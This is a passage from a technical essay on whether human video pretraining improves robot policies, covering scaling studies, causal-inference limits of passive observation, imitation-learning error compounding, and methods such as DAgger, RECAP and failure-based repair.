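With tracked hands, adding the last 2,000 hours of video eliminated the whole benefit. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the tracker makes plausible-looking mistakes when a hand is hidden or the camera moves, and that later training on robot data doesn't correct them. Their own method avoids hand tracking by using latent actions trained to match both the video's appearance and the movement visible in it.

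Each average rests on only 60 attempts, and the results for single tasks vary widely. With tracked hands, success on the cup task went from 50% to 100% to 40% as the amount of video increased. Some of this variation may come from differences between training runs. The comparison also understates how much video the latent actions needed, because the model that produced them had trained on 23,300 hours at every point in the table. Still, extra robot training in place of the human video left success at 53.3%, so the gain to 85.0% didn't come only from longer training.

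Hand tracking can work at larger scales, since EgoScale used it on 20,000 hours of video and Open-HumanWAM on 50,000. The main difficulty may be inconsistency between datasets, because different trackers record the same movement in different coordinates. When Ma and colleagues converted four sources to a common coordinate system, the success rate on new backgrounds rose from 43.2% to 52.2%.

Human video can also do harm when both human and robot data are scarce. In *UniWAM*, adding human data to an equal amount of robot data lowered robots' performance until the collection reached about 1,000 hours. At roughly 5,000 hours of each, human data raised success in randomised scenes from 62.8% to 67.6%. Similarly, Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found that human video helped only after the model had trained on varied robot data.

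Levine takes the Physical Intelligence result as a reason to train on robots first. EgoScale weakens that case, because its scaling study trained on human video and then directly on between 20 and 100 robot demonstrations of each task, and the robots improved. The two findings are compatible if there is more than one way to learn what human and robot movements have in common. Physical Intelligence had 14 hours of human video and a great deal of robot data, while EgoScale had far more human video and far less robot data.

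Levine's other worry was that stronger models would learn to keep people and robots separate, and so gain less from human video. Yuan and colleagues provide a small test. Doubling the size of the language-based part of their vision-language-action model didn't reduce what it gained from human video. Among their world-action models, the one built on a larger video generator gained more than the one built on a smaller one. Neither result fits Levine's prediction, although the range of sizes is narrow. Levine could still be right about the larger world-action model's internal representations, because those for people and robots didn't become more similar as the human data grew.

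### An hour of human video against an hour of robot data

HumanScale claims that human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. Ma and colleagues pretrained the same model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then trained each version on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On 25 tasks missing from those demonstrations, the error in predicting robot actions kept falling with human video but soon stopped falling with robot data. This is surprising because the robot recordings have exact action labels, while the labels for human video are estimates.

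According to the abstract, human video gives a 24% lower error for the same amount of pretraining data, but in the results, that figure is the improvement over a model with no robot or first-person pretraining. The paper also compares its real-robot runs with that baseline, so the 52.5% and 90% higher success rates in the abstract may not measure an advantage over robot data either. For the 25 new tasks, the researchers compared predictions with recorded movements and didn't have a robot attempt the tasks.

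Open-HumanWAM, by much of the same group, was a better test because simulated robots attempted the tasks. With 100 hours of data, robot data had a small advantage in unfamiliar scenes. With 5,000 hours, human video led by 52.3% to 45.6% on new backgrounds and by 27.6% to 22.4% in the fully randomised scenes. Even 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data.

The likely reason is that the robot data was less varied, since most robot recordings come from fixed workstations with scripted tasks. The test may also have made the robot data look worse than it is, because it used only the head camera, though robot recordings often include close-up views from the wrists, and it excluded robots whose base or head camera moved. A developer with varied robot data from many homes might get the opposite result. But the finding undermines the assumption that an hour of robot data must be more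 useful than an hour of human video because it comes from a robot.

### New settings and new tasks

Most of these studies tested whether a robot could do a familiar task in a new place. That is valuable, but it is weaker evidence for general agents than a robot doing a task nobody had demonstrated on a robot.

| Study | Most human video | Robot data still used | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
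| EgoScale, scaling study | 20,000 hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | Neither task nor setting |
| EgoStudy | 1,850 hours | 354 hours, then further simulated training | Mainly the starting conditions |
| LAPT-Scale | 5,000 hours | 250 hours, plus 50 to 200 demonstrations per real task | Position, lighting and background, in one set of tests |
| UniWAM | 5,072 hours | 4,958 hours, plus demonstrations | Background, clutter and table height |
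| Open-HumanWAM, human pretraining | 50,000 hours | 50 demonstrations per task | Background, lighting, clutter and table height |
| HumanScale | 5,000 hours | 1,500 demonstrations | 25 tasks, scored by prediction error |
| Physical Intelligence | 14 hours | The company's full robot collection | Objects, homes and a sorting rule shown only in human video |
| ZimaBlue | 120,000 hours, including robot footage | About 6,000 hours | Whole tasks |

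The benefit in new settings can be large. Ma and colleagues gave two real robots 50 demonstrations each of folding towels, stacking paper cups and two other tasks, then changed the tablecloth and lighting. The robot without first-person pretraining succeeded once in 40 attempts, while the robot with it succeeded 27 times. Rhoda's web video had mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but here human video gave the robot something its 50 demonstrations didn't contain.

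More varied demonstrations could have supplied some of it too. Xiang and colleagues added 500 demonstrations per task with randomised scenes and reached 89.3% in the hard setting of the same simulated benchmark. Their model differs in other ways, but randomising a simulation takes little effort.

Results on new tasks vary widely. On a second benchmark, RoboDojo, the finished Open-HumanWAM model, pretrained only on human video, succeeded at 1.5% of a group of tasks left out of the robot demonstrations. None of the rival models listed reached 4%, but some of the benchmark's tasks need memory or arithmetic, so missing motor skill may not be the only reason. On 20 real-world tasks, a version trained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20.0% of the time without any further training. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to the training data raised this to 30.5%.

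*ZimaBlue* reports by far the best results on tasks that were not in the training data. The success rate was 36.1% with 300 hours of data from the target robot, and 46.1% with 6,000 hours from several kinds of robot. Adding 60,000 hours of video raised it to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%. Video therefore accounts for about 32 points of the reported 42-point rise, though some of that video showed robots.

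This result is the strongest support so far for the weak form of the claim, because success on new tasks rose with the amount of video while the robot data stayed the same. Six thousand hours is still a lot of robot data, and the result doesn't show that a tenth of it would have been enough. JD.com also has a stake in the answer, since it plans to record 10 million hours of human activity.

Dyna Robotics went further and tested its model on 39 tasks before giving it any robot data. Topic Queue reports that every score rose as the amount of human video increased. A model trained without robot data can still move a robot if its developer uses the tracked position of a human hand as the gripper's target, so this result nearly meets the strong form.

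Large collections of robot data remain a serious alternative. On RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark, ZimaBlue beat every model it was compared with except Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which had trained on 100,000 hours of real-robot data. *UniWAM* says Xiaomi-Robotics-1's pretraining data combined teleoperation with recordings made using hand-held grippers, so people supplied some of the movement directly. Even so, 100,000 hours is far more robot data than Jang's argument from scarcity would suggest.

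## Can watching teach what an action would cause?

Training on human video has made robots better at tasks people do on camera, including some that nobody had demonstrated on a robot. An agent also needs to know what would happen if it did something that the people on camera avoided. More footage of the same kind can't always show the effect of such an intervention.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

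The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often cooks burn themselves when they lift a pan bare-handed. A question about doing is how often they would burn themselves if someone made them lift every pan bare-handed. A question about imagining is whether a cook who used a cloth and was fine would have been fine without it.

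Each level of the causal hierarchy needs more detailed information than the one below (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*). The causal hierarchy theorem states that even someone who knew every probability at the level of seeing could almost never work out all the answers at the level of doing (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020, *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*).

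Suppose somebody films cooks lifting 1,000 pans. Half the pans are hot, and the cooks know which ones, but the camera can't show it. Lifting a hot pan with a bare hand always causes a burn, and nothing else does.

| | Hot pans | Cold pans | All pans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted bare-handed | 5 | 475 | 480 |
| Lifted with a cloth | 495 | 25 | 520 |

A video model sees only the last column and the five burns, so it learns that

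P(burn | bare) = 5/480 ≈ 1%.

If an agent lifts every pan bare-handed, its choice no longer depends on the heat:

P(burn | do(bare)) = P(burn | bare, hot) P(hot) + P(burn | bare, cold) P(cold) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50%.

Of the 520 cooks who used a cloth, 495 had a hot pan, so about 95% would have burned themselves without the cloth.

More clips wouldn't help, because they could look just the same in a second kitchen where the pans are never hot, cooks pick up cloths out of habit, and a splash of fat burns one bare hand in 96. An agent that always used its bare hand there would burn itself only about 1% of the time. Even if a model predicted the clips perfectly, nothing in them would show which kitchen they came from. The same problem arises with Schur's television, which might change channel for several reasons, and there the actions are hidden as well.

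How often an agent burns itself depends on how it uses the model. An agent that plans with the 1% figure would skip the cloth to save time and burn itself on half the pans. An agent that copies the cooks' habits without knowing which pans are hot would use its bare hand 48% of the time and burn itself on 24% of the pans, compared with 0.5% for the cooks.

### When an imitator picks the wrong cause

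Imitation can also fail because the agent has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this with two driving models. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well on recordings, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

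A model trained on kitchen videos might learn that people who are already wearing a glove use it to lift a pan. That pattern predicts the clips very well, but it is of little use to a robot that isn't wearing a glove.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to what an imitator could see in simple control tasks and Atari games. With this extra information, which should have made the tasks easier, the imitators needed many more demonstrations or failed completely, even though they predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information played worse than the one without it, despite predicting the demonstrator's actions better.

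They also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where another group trained two driving models, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The model given the path predicted the recorded driving better. But when it drove, it went about half as far as the other model and collided nearly twice as often, though collisions varied a lot.

Developers who judge a model only by how well it predicts held-out recordings won't catch this kind of mistake, because the misleading clue works just as well in those recordings as in the training data. Prediction accuracy is still often a useful guide, since Rhoda and EgoScale both found that better prediction went with better robots.

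*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the version Vedder warned about, in which a policy repeats its previous action. Jang wants models to remember hours of video, which would give them much more history to copy from. A long memory is still worth having, because a robot that forgets it turned on the stove is also dangerous.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that requires more than watching. They train one policy to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that each set of visible inputs represents a guess about what the demonstrator was responding to. The agent then tries guesses in the environment and favours those that earn more reward, or asks an expert what to do in situations where the guesses imply different actions.

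The problem persists despite several fixes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It says that each version of the problem has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert, and that no fix has been shown to work on another version. Some researchers attribute the problem to feedback between an agent's mistakes and what it sees next, rather than to confusion about causes. Both explanations predict trouble once the agent starts choosing its own actions.

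### Mistaking your own choice for a clue

A model that predicts well can also go wrong by treating its own actions as if an expert had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model that watches many rounds correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

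Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in its training data the opened box always contained the prize. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The same reasoning applies to the pans. In the clips, 475 of the 480 pans that cooks lifted bare-handed were cold. If a robot reaches for a pan with its bare gripper and treats that reach as if a cook had chosen it, it will estimate a 99% chance that the pan is cold. The estimate should stay at 50%, because the robot's own reach is not evidence about the pan's temperature.

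Feedback may not correct the delusion quickly. In another of the group's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the agent tries machine 3 and gets nothing, the odds that machine 3 is better than any given rival should be divided by three. But if the agent counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss.

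Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 choices for each way of treating past actions. When the model treated past actions as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of each run.

A developer can label which logged actions were a model's own, but this is harder with video. In a clip, a cook's bare hand on a pan's handle suggests that the pan is cool, because the cook probably knew its temperature. After a robot grips the handle, its next camera frame shows a similar scene, but the model has to account for having put the gripper there without information about the pan's temperature.

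In Ortega and colleagues' remedy, which resembles DAgger, an expert who knows the hidden fact corrects the model's choices. A fixed set of recordings can't supply those corrections in general. If the model chooses differently from the person in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's choice doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different there.

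The effect is small when the agent's observations reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the prize box were made of glass.

### People on video are running experiments

The case for video starts from the fact that filmed people are intervening all the time. When the woman with the kettle tilts it further, she changes the flow of water, and the camera records the result. If everything that influenced her choice is visible in the earlier frames x, then for any action a that people sometimes take in that situation,

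p(x′ | x, a) = p(x′ | x, do(a)),

and watching her is as informative as making her do it.

Many everyday choices come close to this. People tilt kettles by slightly different amounts for no important reason, and the level in the mug is visible. Even in the pan example, if the video shows a flame or steam, a model can compare hot pans with other hot pans. In that comparison, all five bare-handed lifts ended in burns. The comparison is possible only if someone on film lifted a hot pan bare-handed. The pan example shows what can go wrong, but not how common the problem is across a million hours of video, which nobody seems to have measured.

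Narration can supply a reason that the picture leaves out, such as "careful, this has just come out of the oven".

A model might also learn how to discover what it can't observe directly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by training an agent purely to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

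D never affected E during training, directly or indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test. To do well, the agent had to discover this new link, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had worked best during its experiments. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen.

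Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result from Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Given four worked examples of experiments, Chinchilla could work out which property of an object mattered, even when that property hadn't mattered in any of the examples, but only if the examples included written explanations or reasoning.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent learned how to experiment from the recordings but got its causal information from its own experiments. In the kitchen example, a model that had watched cooks flick water at pans before touching them could learn to do the same, and to use a cloth when the water sizzles. It would then be safe in both kitchens without knowing in advance which one it was in.

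This is good evidence that passive training can prepare an agent to learn by acting, but weaker evidence about video, because the training data recorded the expert's actions, the expert experimented in every episode, and there were few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. Video also leaves out sensations people rely on, such as the warmth cooks often check for by holding a palm near the metal.

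### What the theorems assume

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned a causal model of their environment. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't change the parts of the world its score depends on. Diagnosing an illness qualifies, but pouring water into a mug doesn't.
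- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the world are.
- The agent does well after any local change to the environment, meaning a change to one variable that ignores the others, and after any random mixture of such changes. Doing well means scoring within a small amount δ of the best possible policy. The agent knows which change has happened.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions.

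If all this holds, someone who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and if the agent is perfect, the model is exact.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a burn and 0.1 for fetching a cloth, so a good agent uses a cloth whenever more than 10% of pans are hot. Someone cools a random fraction q of the pans and tells the agent what q is. If the agent stops using a cloth once q passes 80%, then the fifth of the hot pans that remain hot at that point must make up 10% of all pans. We can therefore infer from the agent's behaviour that half the pans were hot to begin with.

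People who doubt video pretraining could rightly cite this as proof that an agent needs causal knowledge, and supporters as a reason to expect that knowledge in any agent that works well enough. Neither point settles whether watching is enough to learn it. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data doesn't determine one. The clips fit both kitchens, so an agent trained only on them can't know which rule to use.

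The result assumes that a decision does not affect the relevant parts of the world, which excludes most of what robots do. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect them, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".

Misra and colleagues study when video is enough to learn a useful description of the world's state. Alongside their discouraging result with the grid of mazes, they prove that predicting later frames recovers the underlying state if the video has no irrelevant motion that persists from frame to frame. An agent can then learn a task by reinforcement learning, and the number of practice attempts it needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the network that processes the images.

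This result also requires that the videos cover every state the agent could reach, that different states lead to noticeably different futures, and that people don't base their choices on visual noise. The state must also be identifiable from the image, which rules out pans that look the same hot and cold. Even when all these conditions hold, the agent still needs the practice stage to learn what its own actions do.

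Flicker that changes at random in every frame does little harm, unlike the drifting diamonds in the group's navigation game. With the diamonds present, a model trained to judge whether two frames came from the same video failed completely, probably because it could make that judgment by tracking the diamonds alone.

### Changing one thing in the scene

Whether today's video models have learned what causes what can partly be tested. Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, showed models the start of real experiments, such as objects falling or liquids mixing, and compared their continuations with what happened. The best of eight models scored about 30 out of 100. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos but had the lowest score. Those models are old now, but the gap between visual realism and physical accuracy is still a good reason to doubt Jang's claim that the pixels are the proof.

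Newer tests change part of a scene and check whether the prediction changes as it should. *CRONOS* (2026) simulates a physical event, then changes only the viewpoint, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance. Painting a ball red shouldn't alter how it bounces, but replacing it with a different kind of object might. *What-If World* (2026) is another causal benchmark for world models, designed for those used by agents with bodies.

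*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested longer chains of events in nine models that generate video from an image, using 50 simulated scenes and 2,832 controlled variations on them. If someone takes a domino out of the middle of a row, for instance, the ones before the gap should still fall and the ones after it should stay up. Even in October 2026, the models responded only weakly to physical changes like this.

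Most of the failures examined were more basic, however. The scene didn't stay consistent, or an event that should have happened didn't. If the dominoes melt in a generated video, the video can't show what the model has learned about causes. The models were also general video generators, and training on recorded actions might produce better results.

### Predicting the result of a chosen movement

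Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Ropedia W0, a world model that takes movements as input, on about 10,000 hours of first-person human video and 3,000 hours of robot video. The model receives a starting image, a written description, the camera's path and a drawing of how the hand or gripper moves in each frame, and predicts what the camera will see.

The model does use the hand drawings. Without them, the larger version's score on a standard measure of image accuracy fell by 3.8 decibels, a big drop. But a model can use a hand movement to predict the next frames without having learned what the movement would cause. If people in the training videos touched pans bare-handed only when the pans were cold, a model given a bare hand and a pan should predict that the hand won't be burned.

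The recorded movements can also reveal the result. If a hand closes around a cup and then moves smoothly to the shelf, it is probably holding the cup. A model that receives the whole movement in advance can therefore draw the cup in the hand without having learned what makes a grasp succeed. A robot choosing what to do doesn't yet know whether its grasp will succeed.

Testing the model with robot policies avoids some of this, because the policies choose the movements, including some bad ones. Liu and colleagues had Ropedia W0 predict how well five saved versions of a policy would do in a simulator. Its scores correlated with the simulator's at 0.984 and ranked the versions correctly. On a real humanoid, the correlation was 0.996 across three versions and a human operator. Five and four data points are very few, but the model must have predicted some failures correctly to rank the policies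 so well.

It also helped robots choose among candidate plans, with a separate model scoring the results it predicted.

| Average progress through the task | Simulated robot | Real humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the plans | 53% | 26% |
| Best single version of the policy | 85% | 45% |
| Choice based on Ropedia W0's predictions | 92% | 55% |

This is the best evidence here that a model trained mostly on human video can predict the effects of actions well enough to be useful. But trained policies generated the candidate plans, so most were presumably reasonable. The 3,000 hours of robot video may also have contributed a lot.

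Actions that people rarely take are still largely untested. The group's benchmark, about an hour of a remote-controlled humanoid doing housework, deliberately keeps failed grasps and recoveries. That would be a good test, but the published results don't score the failures separately, and the image-accuracy measures average over the whole picture, where a dropped cup may cover only a small area. The group also acknowledges that the model's inputs describe camera and hand movement but not contact or the physics of objects.

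### Kittens, babies and marbles

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein asked how much a young animal can learn by looking. They put kittens, two at a time, in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked, while a system of bars moved the other through the same turns in a gondola. Both saw much the same things for three hours a day. Eight of the ten pairs had lived in darkness until then.

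After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens in the gondolas did neither reliably. They had apparently not learned to use their eyes to guide their bodies from seeing moving images alone.

The kittens from the gondolas behaved normally after two days of running around in a lit room, so the experiment doesn't settle the question in favour of Levine and Sutton. Supporters of video pretraining could say that looking had prepared the kittens to learn quickly, but the experiment can't show that either, because it had no comparison group that went straight from darkness to the lit room. Many robot studies also lack this kind of control, a learner that practises equally but hasn't watched.

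Later work weakened the claim that self-movement is essential. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens unable to walk around could still learn to avoid a drop if they had interesting moving things to watch. Held and Hein's passive kittens moved less, but they may also have paid less attention.

Research on babies still favours learning by moving over learning by watching. In a 2013 study, Audun Dahl, Joseph Campos and colleagues worked with babies who couldn't yet crawl, and randomly chose some of them to practise driving a small motorised cart. When researchers later lowered the babies over an apparent drop, the hearts of those who had practised sped up more than the hearts of those who hadn't. Karen Adolph found that such knowledge can be tied to a particular way of moving. Babies who had learned to avoid steep slopes as crawlers went straight over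 the edge when they began to walk.

Toddlers can nevertheless learn causes by watching, especially by watching people. In 2012 Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik showed children two identical objects, only one of which made something happen some distance away. Children as young as two then chose the right object to produce the effect themselves. The youngest were more likely to do so if they had seen a person make it happen than if the object had moved on its own. But even they had already spent two years acting on the world, while video models begin training with no such experience.

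## Missing failures, recoveries and retries

Recordings of people show fewer mistakes than people actually make, and a clumsy learner makes more mistakes than the people recorded. An agent trained on these recordings may therefore see how a task should go but not what to do when something goes wrong.

### How mistakes disappear

Suppose the woman with the kettle is filming a tutorial and spills one pour in ten. If she films again after each spill and uploads only the good take, the uploaded video shows no spills, even without any editing. Most YouTube videos show no signs of editing, so choosing which takes to upload may remove more mistakes than editing does.

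Even complete, uncut recordings of experts show few failures. An expert's fingers close around the handle in the right place nearly every time, so the video rarely shows what to do when they close 3 cm to the left. A robot that is still learning will often make errors like this.

People also make different mistakes from robots. Researchers who study instructional video distinguish procedural mistakes, such as skipping or swapping a step, from execution mistakes, such as using the wrong technique or quantity, according to *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026). A person making coffee might forget the sugar, while a robot with the recipe in its prompt is more likely to miss the spoon when reaching for it, a mistake few adults make.

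Nobody seems to have measured how often mistakes and corrections occur in web video as a whole. The closest evidence comes from research datasets. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) describe the existing recordings of step-by-step tasks as having "limited and inconsistent mistake and correction traces", so mistakes are hard to find even in footage that researchers collected on purpose.

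Some groups make datasets that contain failures, recoveries and retries. *EgoOops* (2024) is a set of first-person videos of people following written instructions, with labels for six types of mistake. In one type, the person picks up the wrong object, notices and puts it back. In another, they redo a step they got wrong.

Loginova and Keller instead added mistakes to 50 clean recordings. A language model rewrote the list of steps, and a video generator produced new clips to match, such as a spilled latte followed by wiping up and pouring again. This gave them 102 mistakes and 27 corrections. The ratio doesn't measure how often people fix their mistakes, because the researchers set the probabilities by hand, guided by psychological theory. Such clips can test whether a model notices a mistake, but they are less suitable for teaching a robot to recover, because the generator may get the physics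 of a spill wrong.

### What a slip costs

Suppose a task takes T steps and a policy slips on each step with probability ε. If it can't recover, it finishes only by never slipping:

P(finish) = (1 − ε)^T.

With a 1% chance of slipping and 100 steps, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the policy immediately repairs a fraction r of its slips, only the remaining slips matter:

P(finish) = (1 − ε(1 − r))^T.

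A policy that repairs nine slips in ten finishes 0.999^100 of the time, or about 90%.

| Slips on 1% of steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs none | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Repairs 90% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Repairs 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Repairing nine slips in ten helps as much as making slips ten times rarer, provided that repairs take no time and one slip doesn't make another more likely. The second condition is especially doubtful for a policy trained by behaviour cloning, because its training covers only situations that the demonstrator reached. After a slip, the policy may be in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to slip again.

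In the worst case, it stays lost until the end. The first slip happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of ruined steps is

Σ_{t=1}^{T} ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2

when εT is small. With one slip per 1,000 steps, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps on average and a 200-step task loses about 19. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because the policy has twice as many chances to slip and, on average, twice as much left to ruin.

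Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. If an imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator reaches, its total loss over a task of T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε, and on some tasks the gap does grow that fast.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, then introduced DAgger, in which an expert corrects the imitator in the situations it reaches. Apart from a constant, the imitator's extra cost is then at most

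uTε,

where ε is now its error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could always get back on track within five steps, u would be about 5. At one slip per 1,000 steps, the 100-step task would lose about half a step and the 200-step task about one, so the loss grows in proportion to the length. But if a single slip can smash the mug, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

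Later theory complicates this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, even an imitator that can ask the expert questions does no better than behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that cloning's error can grow only linearly with the length of the task, even without corrections, if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy applies at every step, and the model can represent that policy exactly. The chance of straying at any point in the task then depends on the number of demonstrations, not the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall, as a share of the total reward, didn't grow as the episodes got longer.

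Those imitators copied trained programs with the same bodies and controls as their own. A robot probably can't represent a person's policy exactly, because of the embodiment gap and hidden information. So the theory doesn't prove that a robot trained on video will get lost, but the conditions that would protect it mostly don't hold.

### Recordings that keep the mistakes

Supporters of video pretraining can point to unedited recordings. A coding livestream shows the bug, the failed fix and the next attempt. Someone playing a video game may miss the same jump twenty times in a row. A factory worker who wears a camera for a whole shift will sometimes drop things.

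Even a perfect take probably contains many small corrections. When the woman pours slightly too fast, she eases the kettle back before it becomes a mistake. A model could learn from these corrections how to recover from small deviations, but not how to recover when a hand misses the kettle completely.

The volume of video may also make up for how rarely it shows recoveries. To take invented numbers, suppose people on film do something with their hands every ten seconds, and one action in 1,000 is a visible slip that they then repair. A million hours of video would contain 360,000 repairs. These would be spread over every kind of object and accident, but it is hard to believe that none would be useful.

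A more serious difficulty is that behaviour cloning also copies mistakes. A policy cloned from a coding livestream learns to write bugs as well as fix them, so training needs a signal that shows which actions helped.

### Robots that learn from their own failures

Physical Intelligence has a method for this, called RECAP, which it applies to failures that its robots produce themselves. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π∗0.6*, a robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, an operator takes over to correct the robot. A value model then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, written as V = −(steps remaining), with a large negative value for failure. A stretch of N steps has an advantage of

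A = V(after) − V(before) − N.

For example, suppose a robot holding a kettle should need 60 more steps to finish its task. It spends 10 steps improving its grip and should then need only 40 more, so A = −40 + 60 − 10 = 10. If it instead spills during those 10 steps and should then need 90 more, A = −90 + 60 − 10 = −40.

During training, the policy gets the words "Advantage: positive" with actions that score above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" with the others. At deployment, it gets the positive label. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without imitating them. In principle, a value model could also label the mistakes in a livestream, if it could infer what the streamer was trying to do.

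RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, a robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or extra demonstrations, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues don't think corrections alone would be enough. Taking over from a robot disrupts what it is doing, operators vary in quality, and they can't do much about subtle problems such as overall speed. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who always gives the right answer. The group uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

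These results show that a robot can learn to avoid its own failures, but they provide little evidence about human video. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations and then needed hundreds of attempts at each task.

### Human video as a guide to repairs

In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether human video could help a robot learn more from fewer attempts. They pretrained a policy, a dynamics model (a world model) and a value model on about a million samples from three research datasets of people handling objects. The value model plays the same role as in RECAP. The training used the position of each wrist and how far each hand was closed, so the data wasn't plain footage.

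Human video contains few failures of the kind robots have, so the group let a robot practise on its own for about three hours. It made roughly 400 attempts at simple actions such as closing a drawer, and about a quarter failed. The group used these attempts to adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot. For each test task, they then trained the policy on 25 teleoperated demonstrations and put it through two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and labelled the outcomes but didn't show the robot what it should have done.

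The three models worked that out together:

1. For a moment in a failed attempt, the system finds a similar moment in a successful one.
2. The policy proposes several movements that suit the current scene but lean towards what worked before.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each proposal, and the value model scores it.
4. The best proposal replaces the failed action in the training data.

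Average success over seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks done by a mobile robot, it rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after the first round of practice and to 85.3% after the second. The group also varied the earlier training to see which parts of it affected success on those five tasks.

| Training before the two rounds of practice | Final success |
|---|---|
| No human video | 52.0% |
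| Half of the human video | 60.0% |
| Robot recordings in place of human video, same amount | 61.3% |
| All of the human video, without the 400 robot attempts | 65.3% |
| All of the human video and the 400 robot attempts | 85.3% |

The first and last rows provide the control needed to test the weak form, and the 33-point difference between them is large. Oddly, the second half of the video helped about three times as much as the first, and each score comes from only 75 attempts, so the exact sizes of these gains may not replicate. The human and robot recordings also differed in viewpoint and in the tasks they showed.

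A policy can exploit errors in a world model to get high predicted scores for actions that don't work, as the review *Physical AI* (2026) warns. Chen and colleagues therefore tried some of the proposed repairs on the real robot, starting from 30 moments when it had gone wrong. The repair that the models ranked highest succeeded 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest once. The rankings were clearly informative, but even the top-ranked repair failed in more than a third of cases.

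Human video also helped a policy that had learned from robots. The group trained π0.5, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, on the same 25 demonstrations per task. It succeeded 62.7% of the time, rising to 68.0% with a version of RECAP and 88.0% with the new repairs. The group ran RECAP without human corrections and with 40 attempts per task, far fewer than Physical Intelligence used, so this result doesn't show that RECAP is a weak method.

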